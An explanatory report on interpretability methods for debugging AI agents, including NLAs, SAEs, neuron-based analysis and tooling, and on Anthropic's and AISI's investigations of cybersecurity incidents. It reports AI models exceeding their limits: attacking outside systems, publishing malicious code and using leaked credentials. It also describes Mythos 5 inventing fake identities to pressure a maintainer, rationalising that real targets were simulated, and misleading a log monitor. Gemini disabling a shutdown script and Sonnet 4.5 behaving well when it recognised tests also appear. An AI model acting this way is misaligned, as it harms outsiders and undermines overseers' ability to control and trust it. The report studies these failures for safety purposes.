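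Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a controlled audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An auditing agent with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Those tools had done better in earlier audits, but only by leading the auditor to the training data behind the behaviour, and that data wasn't available here.

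A success rate of 13% is still low. If attempts were independent, ten would have about a 75% chance of including at least one right answer, but the developer would have to recognise it among the wrong ones.

The big risk with NLAs is that their descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model has read, and the rate hardly falls during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be right. Removing a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

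Investigators want to know what the model was thinking, but claims about that are harder to check than claims about the text, which anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one such claim, that a model suspects it is being tested, by changing how realistic the test looked. More realistic versions led to fewer descriptions of suspicion, as expected if the NLA is picking up something real, although the model's belief itself can't be observed.

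Critics in *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum discussion, object that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of an NLA's description. An SAE has the advantage that a fixed formula determines whether a feature is active, and the investigator can look up other passages that activate it, though its labels may be wrong. If an NLA's description is that the CarMax agent expects a search field, the verbaliser might have extracted only the fact that this is a car site and filled in the rest with plausible text. The investigator should at least check whether the NLA gives the same description for steps where the agent chose a valid action.

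### Do neurons need untangling?

SAEs and NLAs both assume that the model's own units are too hard to read. This assumption came under attack in October 2026, when Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that most neurons in modern language models are understandable as they are. Cammarata had started the OpenAI project that could explain fewer than 2% of GPT-2's neurons. With better tools and newer models, the picture looks quite different. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since a neuron can be positive or negative.)

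On this account, neurons that seem to mix unrelated ideas mostly began with one idea and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things. Cammarata also revisits InceptionV1, the image model that did much to convince researchers that neurons mix unrelated ideas. Ordinary improvements to its architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

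Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how far into the weak activations the rater looks. A generous rater might accept "do it yourself" as part of the "iy" job, but the neuron's "iy" label would still mislead an investigator who saw it on a failing step.

If Cammarata is broadly right, debugging would benefit considerably. Neurons are part of the model, so investigators wouldn't have to train a second network or worry about whether its reconstructions are accurate. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so investigators could rank neurons by attribution as they would SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's, and built a method for tracing circuits through them. Such a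 circuit wouldn't need error nodes to make up for a transcoder's mistakes, but it would still have to account for attention.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, measured how many neurons a model uses at once by keeping only the most active neurons in each layer on each token and setting the others to zero. In one Qwen model, keeping 320 of the 4,096 available neurons raised the loss by only 2.9%.

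That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. The share of neurons a model needs falls with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed per token rises about twentyfold. This is a problem for reading all the neurons involved in an agent's decision, but less of a problem for reading only the 20 with the highest attribution. The test also measures sparsity, not whether the neurons have a clear meaning.

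*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) tests a neuron's meaning more directly by looking at what it adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions have little else in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. Its automatic label doesn't mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

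They read these contributions with the J-lens, which translates a direction inside the model into words by averaging its estimated downstream effects over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and describe a version of the lens that mostly discards those positions.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons are useful. Neurons chosen without any labelled examples detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a trained classifier. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. As with SAEs, a trained classifier is still hard to beat at detection when labelled examples are available.

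Both sides could be partly right. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress concepts in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The residual stream has more need for compression because it has to carry information from every layer in limited space, and compressing everywhere would create too much interference. If so, an investigator still needs something like an SAE to read the CarMax agent's state at the end of its prompt, but might do better with neurons when tracing which MLP computations produced that state.

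### How the research groups have moved

Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, and concluded that this work had revealed little about what SAEs were good for. The team now judges methods by whether they help with a concrete task. It gave SAE research a lower priority because the results didn't seem to justify the field's investment, but it still considers SAEs a powerful way to discover unexpected things.

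Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one influence on the team. The model behaved perfectly on tests of misalignment, partly because it recognised that they were tests. Anthropic computed the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted this vector from the model's activations. The model then showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. SAE features did no better than this simple vector.

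In the other case, the DeepMind team explained an agent failure without inspecting the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a command-line environment and had been told it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

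Some researchers dislike the new approach. One commenter on the proposal argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody can predict how they will be useful. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that judging interpretability against simple text-only methods favours methods that score well over those that improve understanding. A developer with a broken agent has good reason to favour methods that score well. It is less clear that the whole field should, because the methods developers use today came out of the more ambitious research.

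Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from its long-term programme of breaking models into interpretable components and describing how they interact. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

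Both groups now put practical problems first, but they differ in emphasis. DeepMind advises starting with the simplest method, which for an agent often means reading its reasoning. The shutdown case, for example, was easy to solve because Gemini had written down what confused it. Anthropic is motivated partly by a concern that reading a model's reasoning will work less well as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

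## What did looking inside add to real incident investigations?

In most studies so far, researchers chose a fault in advance and designed a test for it. An incident investigation instead starts from something an agent has already done, often after thousands of steps, and investigators don't know beforehand what to look for inside the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) used log reading, questioning, resampling and internal tools on the same runs, so we can compare what each contributed.

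### A conclusion that had to be revised

The Claude models in these incidents were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and four models attacked outsiders' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used a credential that one of them leaked to get into a company's database.

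When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents, on 30 July 2026, it described them as closer to operational failures. The models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what the models believed. In September it withdrew that reading. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on (biased reasoning) and kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm (recklessness). It also accepts that it shouldn't have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

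The two diagnoses call for different fixes. Closing the connection and writing a clearer prompt would help a lot if the model simply mistakes the internet for a simulation. But if it interprets mixed evidence in whatever way lets it continue, the problem could recur wherever the evidence is mixed, so the developer also has to change the training.

### Five measurements of one run

Anthropic most closely examined the Mythos 5 run, which lasted more than 1,800 actions. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) in the table describes an activation in words. The T-lens is a second internal tool, explained below.

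| Method | What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Evidence called real during the run, against the same evidence shown one piece at a time | 1% against 79% |
| Follow-up questions | Answers admitting a possible real-world effect, soon after the model chose its plan, against about 180 actions later | about 88% against 15% |
| Resampling | Replays that stopped after a reminder of the task's scope, when it came last, against three turns earlier | 90% against 40% |
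| NLA | Actions the model described as simulated that carried a "this is real" signal | 44 of 234 (19%) |
| T-lens | Positions with elevated words of doubt where the model called the environment simulated, against a control | 11.6% against 8.2% |

Mythos 5 was evidently able to recognise signs that it was dealing with real systems. When separate copies of the model saw each tool result without the rest of the run, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. This undermines the July conclusion, although the written reasoning fits that conclusion when read on its own. In that reasoning, Mythos 5 described the evidence as part of a simulation 72% of the time and ignored the question of whether it was real 27% of the time.

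The gap between 1% and 79% probably overstates the bias, though. The separate copies had to answer the question, whereas the agent was free to ignore it. They also hadn't read the prompt, and an agent told it has no internet access has some reason to expect a simulation. The 1% is only three cases, which implies the comparison covered about 270 actions.

Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 follow-up questions about whether its actions might affect real systems. The answer was usually yes just after the model had settled on its plan, but yes answers then became less and less common. The harness condensed the agent's history into a summary twice during the run. The share of yes answers fell to nearly zero after the first summary and jumped to about 40% after the second, so the model's stated belief seems to have depended on how its history was worded as well as on the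 evidence.

The wording of the question mattered too. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of answers when it was told that no operator would read them. When it did admit a risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or narrowed its actions only 7% of the time. Anthropic points out that two contradictory answers can't both be honest reports of a belief. Still, the contradictions are only weak evidence that the model was hiding something, because language models often change their answers under pressure.

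### What made the agent stop?

The resampling experiments are more informative because they test what the actions depended on. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Anthropic edited the latest tool output to make it look more clearly real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. This suggests that the belief the model expressed wasn't driving its action at that point.

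Doubt wasn't enough to deter Mythos 5, but a stronger edit was. When one added line stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The reminder of scope was a user message restricting the agent to the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in the context, 55% when one turn followed it, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The figures are all multiples of five, which would fit 20 replays per condition. If there were 20, the drop from 90% to 40% is real (a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 75 percentage points), but the differences between one, two and three turns could easily be chance.

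Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. But when the reminder is inserted earlier, the turns after it still come from the original run, so the edited history shows an agent that received the instruction and carried on anyway. In a real run, an agent that stops 90% of the time would rarely get that far. So the 40% may partly reflect how a model behaves after seeing itself disobey. A cleaner test would insert the reminder, let the model continue freely, and count how many runs later return to the forbidden action.

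Even so, this result suggests a change developers could try, having the harness repeat the scope before every action. None of the results from looking inside the model suggested a change as specific.

### What the internal tools found

The template lens, or T-lens, scores how much an activation resembles the activations that usually come just before a given word. To make the template for a word $w$, researchers collect its $N_w$ occurrences in a body of text and average the activation $h_i$ that precedes each one:

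$$t_w = \frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{i=1}^{N_w} h_i$$

They then compare a new activation with the template. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a template of (1, 2) for "perhaps" and (2, −1) for "certainly". If the model's activation is (2, 3), its cosine similarity is 0.99 with "perhaps" and 0.12 with "certainly". The model may still write "simulated", but its state resembles the one that normally precedes an expression of doubt. For the CarMax agent, an investigator could score the end of the prompt for "search" before the agent had written anything.

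In the Mythos 5 run, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored slightly higher where the model was calling the environment simulated, even though no such words appeared in its text. The effect is small. If the control's 8.2% is the background rate, it accounts for about 70% of the positions in the 11.6%. The effect may also reflect ordinary word prediction. "This is probably simulated" is a natural English sentence, so a model about to write "simulated" may be in a state similar to the one before "probably" because either word could come next. How well the control deals with this depends on whether its sentences left equally natural places for a hedge.

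The NLA results are more striking to read. At one point the model's reasoning referred to a "simulated internet", while the NLA described the network as real and the agent as able to reach outside addresses. Anthropic counted only cases where the surrounding text didn't mention "real" or question the simulation, because the NLA could otherwise have taken the word from that text.

The figure of 44 out of 234 is hard to interpret without a comparison. NLAs often add false details, so an NLA might also describe things as real in 19% of actions in an exercise that truly was simulated. The word "real" is also ambiguous. For example, one description was that a "real" checkout page had loaded, which could just mean that the page worked. Running the same NLA on a properly isolated exercise would provide a baseline.

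Anthropic also applied NLAs to Mythos 5's answers to the follow-up questions, looking for signs that the model was rationalising. Because an NLA can describe the same activation differently each time, Anthropic sampled five descriptions per activation and flagged an answer only if at least three of the five showed these signs on at least ten tokens. Of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4%) were flagged. For these answers, the NLA typically described the model as "building a justification for continuing".

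Anthropic itself offers a benign reading of these descriptions. The model had been asked about its situation and was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, and it would probably have continued afterwards. A description like "building a justification for continuing" may therefore only summarise the text, not reveal a hidden motive.

Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. That seems fair. The two tools gave consistent results, but both read the same model's activations, so they could both be responding to the same harmless feature of the text. Anthropic also doesn't report any experiments that changed the activations. If a "this is real" state existed and affected the agent's behavior, strengthening it should make the agent stop more often. Steering with an edited NLA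 description would be one way to test this.

In the case of the tool that returned 492, the investigators had two specific explanations, and the attribution graph supported one because the number 491 had a traceable source. Whether the model really believed it was in a simulation is a much vaguer question. It isn't obvious what state would count as the belief, and Anthropic says its own researchers sometimes disagreed about this.

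### Which evidence did the investigators trust?

Anthropic writes that in practice it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about resampling and internal tools, which are sensitive to how researchers set them up and leave more room for interpretation.

This is a little surprising, since trusting the written reasoning led to the July mistake. The assessment partly resolves the tension by placing most confidence in comparisons between conditions. A single grader's rate could be badly off, but its errors should largely cancel out when it scores two versions of the same transcript. By that standard, the strongest results are the edits that changed what the model wrote but not its actions. The 79% figure is also a comparison, though a less even one, while the 19% from the NLA has no comparison figure.

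The written reasoning also misled an automated monitor, a language model that Anthropic used to read the logs after the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when the reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it was included, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat them as permitted. In an earlier result, removing an agent's reasoning from its log made injected errors much harder to find. Written reasoning can apparently help when looking for honest mistakes but mislead when looking for misconduct, so it makes sense to run a monitor both with and without it.

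### Two other models, two other faults

The second incident involved an unreleased research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. When its target machine shut down on schedule, the model searched for it, reached the internet and used roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica and broke into an outside system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

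Its bias looks milder than Mythos 5's. During its deliberation it called 31% of the evidence real, compared with 66% when a separate copy was shown each piece individually. Whenever Anthropic suggested that its reasoning had been biased, it also agreed at least partly.

The ending looks reassuring in the log, but resampling suggests that it was lucky. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off if the replay began with a written thought that the situation was real, and never if it began with a thought that the situation was simulated. The written belief controlled the action here, unlike the beliefs Mythos 5 expressed under edited evidence. A different edit gave the model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty. The model then gave up every time within four turns of discovering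 that its target was gone, so an exit command is another plausible fix.

The internal tools revealed less in this run. The NLA consistently signalled rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Otherwise, the tools gave no sign that the model was withholding doubts in its reasoning. This negative result is useful because a tool that found hidden doubts in every run would be worthless, but the NLA may have missed some doubts.

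Anthropic also asked this model whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that the target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 had a stable rationalisation signal. As a control, Anthropic looked at responses in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, and found no reliable signal. There can't have been many such responses to this question, because the model didn't continue in only 15 of the 225 cases where it answered no. If the signal were as common in those 15 as in the 210, there would still be about a 48% chance of finding it in none of them.

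The third model, Claude Opus 4.7, had a different fault. It had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It knew that the company was real, and assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Anthropic located this assumption by editing the text:

| Added to the transcript | Replays that acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | about 67% |
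| A banner forbidding access | about 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that access was forbidden made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made none. Anthropic reached this diagnosis without using the activations, and a developer could act on it by stating in the prompt which systems the agent may touch.

### Looking for the cause in training

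Explaining the faulty step doesn't show why the model reasons that way. Anthropic searched the training of its recent models for a root cause of the biased reasoning and didn't find a single one.

The first test used 12 simulated scenarios that tempt a model to reason its way past a restriction. A language model scored the bias from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6, although Anthropic wasn't tracking this behaviour when it trained them.

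Next, it looked for the habit in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Milder versions, such as arguing that a shortcut was fine because the tests wouldn't check for it, turned up in about 2% to 4% of training episodes. The rate didn't rise over training for any of the five models examined, whereas one might expect a rise if the rewards were teaching the habit.

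In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 used the same excuse as in the incident, justifying reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly, that a website or application was simulated. Anthropic suggests that practising in so many simulated environments may have biased its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. This is plausible, but the excuse became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, so this bias doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than other models trained in similar ways.

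The clearest lead came from a training experiment. Some of Anthropic's training tasks are deliberately impossible and reward the model only for accepting that they can't be done. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It has since resumed training from a midway checkpoint, which had an average bias score of about 5.2, with more of these tasks included. The resulting model scored about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

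This shows that the extra training reduces the bias in simulated tests, but not that the missing tasks caused the incident. The reduced score is still higher than the newer models' scores. The evidence came from graded transcripts and comparing versions of the model. Features could still help here because the two versions share a history and differ in how biased they are, the same situation that suited OpenAI's comparison of persona features before and after training.

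### A second investigation, from outside the developer

Mythos 5 also committed most of the misconduct in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and couldn't yet tell to what extent the agent thought the scenario was fictional.

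Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. It called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). This is a firmer judgement than the September assessment made about the model's reasoning, but it concerns something easier to establish, since anyone who reads the log can see that the agent posed as people who didn't exist. The NLAs and T-lens had not settled whether it also misrepresented its own beliefs in its reasoning.

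AISI's researchers worked from the agent's behaviour, its written reasoning and its answers to questions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary of the agent's history from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With each version, they let the agent continue with simulated tools and separately asked it about the maintainer.

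After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 31%). Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm.

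Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning", and they tested for it using only text. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. In one, the model concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because of a settings file for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such files too. Careless reasoning should produce errors in both directions, but every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the situation was a simulation, which allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did.

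The test is imperfect because the maintainer really was a person, so a model arguing for the truth had good arguments available and less need for bad ones. A fairer version would include some cases where the maintainer was simulated and check whether the errors still leaned the same way. Even so, the test gives more direct evidence of bias than the NLA signals do, and other researchers can check each argument.

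The researchers list their reliance on what the models wrote as a limitation, because it is unclear how to verify it. They add that they couldn't have understood the incident at all without the written reasoning. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks to investigate the September incidents, and AISI is sharing its own transcripts with METR.

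### Why did the newer models behave better?

AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The newer Claude models did worse in Anthropic's own simulation of such incidents, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including faking an identity, and its automated auditor tried to provoke misconduct, so neither set of rates is much evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

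XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the newer Claude models did better in both tests, but that the two organisations disagree about why. One explanation is better training, which Anthropic's experiment with impossible tasks supports. The other is that the newer models are better at noticing when they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to alignment.

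Internal tools could help more with this question than they did with the question of what Mythos 5 believed. Anthropic has already steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from the idea that it was being tested, then measured how much its misbehaviour increased. Doing the same to Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in these scenarios, with random directions as a control, would test the second explanation directly. If their attack rates stayed low, better training would be the more likely reason.

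## What tools, access and computing does it take?

Anthropic could apply NLAs to Mythos 5 because it holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. AISI's researchers studied the same model through its behaviour and what it wrote. Developers whose agents run on a commercial model are mostly limited to the same kind of evidence.

### Who can read the activations?

Ordinary commercial services let people use a model but not read its internals, as NDIF's *Get Started* points out. Some also leave out data needed for a replay. For example, OpenAI's public API returns the log probabilities of tokens but not their IDs, according to the documentation of Agent-lightning, a framework for training agents.

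A team using a closed model can still save full prompts, edit them and resample. It could also run its logs through an open model, as the Diplomacy study did, but the features would then describe the text rather than the agent's computation. It is slightly better to check whether an open model makes the same mistake on the same prompt. If it does, the team might be able to form a hypothesis from the open model's features and test it on the closed model by editing the prompt.

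A developer can download an open-weight model and run it. Using the model through someone else's API usually isn't enough, because the API returns only text. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 15 GB of memory, which is manageable on one GPU. Larger models are harder to run, but the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts some large open models and lets researchers run experiments on their internals for free. The prompts have to leave the developer's machines, though, which could rule out NDIF for logs that contain customer data.

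### Capturing activations

Most tools capture activations with hooks. A hook is a small function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen point, where it can copy or change the activation.

TransformerLens is a widely used library for inspecting a model's internals. Its older versions had to reimplement every type of model, so support for new models lagged and the copies could differ subtly from the originals. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a redesign that keeps the Hugging Face version of a model and adds hooks to it. The April release supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, but at launch it lacked the old option for splitting a model across several GPUs.

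Before the redesign, the default was to adjust a model's weights on loading, which shifts the residual stream without changing the output. Version 3.0 leaves the weights alone unless the user asks for the old processing. An SAE trained on activations from one setting may poorly reconstruct activations from the other, so it is worth checking which setting its developers used.

NNsight is a Python package that gives access to activations, gradients and parameters. NDIF accepts the same code, so an investigator can write an experiment on a small local model and then run it remotely on a large one.

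Both libraries can be slow on long runs. *vLLM-Lens*, open code from the UK government, adds capture and steering to vLLM, the serving program that many developers already use. Its developers tested it by having OPT-30B, an older open model, complete 1,000 prompts while saving one layer's activations for every token. vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than vLLM alone, but 8 times as fast as using Hugging Face's library directly and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was also 11 times as fast as the version of NNsight for vLLM, though an update to NNsight was expected to close that gap on a single GPU. The developers ran the comparison on the cluster they had tuned their own tool for, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

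vLLM-Lens also works on very large models. On 16 H100 GPUs, it ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes. It only handles the residual stream, however. That is enough for probes, steering and reading SAE features, but attribution needs gradients, so an investigator would still need something like NNsight for the steps that look interesting.

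### Is there a dictionary for the model?

SAELens is the usual software for training SAEs and loading released ones. Its SAEs work with activations from any of the capture tools. Using a released SAE saves a lot of work, but it works only for the model and layer it was trained on.

The most complete set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models, and SAELens can load its SAEs. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) is an older set for Llama. People also publish single SAEs, such as Chanin's *Qwen2.5 7B IT SAE*.

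| Model | Layers covered | Features per SAE | Base or chat version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | all | 16,000 to about 1 million | both | Google DeepMind |
| Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | all | 32,000 to 128,000 | base, except Qwen3.5-27B | *Qwen-Scope* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | all | 32,000 and 128,000 | base | He and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | layer 20 | 65,000 | chat | Chanin |

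The last row would suit the CarMax agent, which runs on that model. Aghzal and colleagues applied their SAE at the last layer, although steering had worked best at layer 17, which is closer to layer 20.

The difference between base and chat versions matters because agents run on chat models, whose prompts contain special markers between turns. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that SAEs trained on a base model or on web text gave interesting features but transferred less well to chat. Goodfire suspected that many influential features are active on the markers, which ordinary text doesn't contain. A base-model SAE may still be useful, but an investigator should check its reconstruction error on the agent's prompts, especially at the markers.

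Neuronpedia also lists SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Olmo 3. None of the sets mentioned here covers Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 or Qwen 3.8 Max, which are among the most capable open models.

Training missing SAEs can take little computing or a great deal, depending on how much of the model they have to cover. Google DeepMind (2024) trained the hundreds of SAEs in the first Gemma Scope with about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. A developer who trains one SAE for one layer needs only a small fraction of that computing and storage.

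### Browsing features and drawing graphs

Neuronpedia shows the passages that activate each feature, its automatic label and the words it makes more likely. For some models, visitors can also enter text and see which features respond. But the *Qwen Scope* page only lets visitors browse the features, so an investigator has to compute the activations elsewhere and look up the feature numbers. The site's code has been open since March 2025, and in August 2026 Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, a separate engine for running such experiments.

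The Circuit-Tracer library builds attribution graphs using transcoders for Gemma 2 and 3, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 up to 14B and gpt-oss 20B. The smallest Gemma 2 model fits on a free cloud GPU with 15 GB of memory. Gemma 3 needs a slower, experimental mode. According to Hanna and colleagues, the library keeps at most 7,500 features in a graph by default, which is plenty for a sentence but fewer than one for every two tokens of a 20,000-token agent prompt.

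Larger transcoders give more detailed graphs but take more computing. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of 262,000 features for finding features to steer, but suggests 16,000 for tracing circuits in bigger models.

Standard graphs don't explain the model's attention, which is a serious gap when debugging an agent that chooses an item from a list. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents a version from Fudan University that adds nodes for attention. This version is available for Qwen3-1.7B, which is much smaller than the models most developers would use for an agent.

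### What the vendors document

Kiji Inspector, from the software company Dataiku, is aimed directly at agents. The code is open, and Hapke and Cardozo (2026), in *Explaining AI agent decisions with the kiji inspector™*, describe six steps:

1. A language model writes pairs of similar requests that need different tools.
2. The software records the activation at the token where the agent commits to a tool.
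3. It trains an SAE on those activations.
4. It compares the pairs to find features associated with each tool.
5. A language model labels the features.
6. A test checks whether the labels predict which tokens activate the features.

Ready-made SAEs are available for two sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, and experimental ones for Gemma 3 27B. Hapke and Cardozo ran their experiments on four B200 GPUs and think smaller studies could use less.

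Hapke and Cardozo write that the resulting report shows which features "drove" a decision, but none of the six steps removes or steers a feature, so the steps can establish only that a feature is associated with a choice. In their example pair, one request asks for the latest version of a product and the other asks to set it, so a feature that separates the two might respond to the word "set" and play no part in choosing the tool. Wu and colleagues had to shuffle the tool list to rule out this kind of confusion. Hapke and Cardozo also say the tool has caught agents picking the right tool for the wrong reason, but their announcement doesn't give an example.

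Goodfire's website lists a product called Silico, which has a version for language models and is available on request. A developer considering it should ask which models it supports and whether it tests its explanations by intervening on the model.

Hosted tools can also disappear. In September 2024, Goodfire released a chat interface for Llama 3 8B that ranked SAE features by attribution and let people turn them up or down. By February 2026, it had retired that demo and its SAE API. Anyone whose debugging depends on a particular dictionary should keep a copy of it and its labels.

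### How much data does one run produce?

Suppose the CarMax agent's model, Qwen2.5-7B, processes a run of 100,000 tokens. Each activation is a list of 3,584 numbers at two bytes each, or about 7 KB. One layer therefore takes

$$100{,}000 \times 3{,}584 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.7 \text{ GB}$$

and all 28 layers take about 20 GB. A thousand such runs would fill 20 TB.

Saving only the active SAE features takes much less space than saving the original activations. If 100 features are active on each token and each takes 6 bytes (four for its index and two for its strength), one layer needs about 60 MB for 100,000 tokens. But this discards whatever the SAE couldn't reconstruct, so nobody can later apply a better SAE or train a probe on the original activations.

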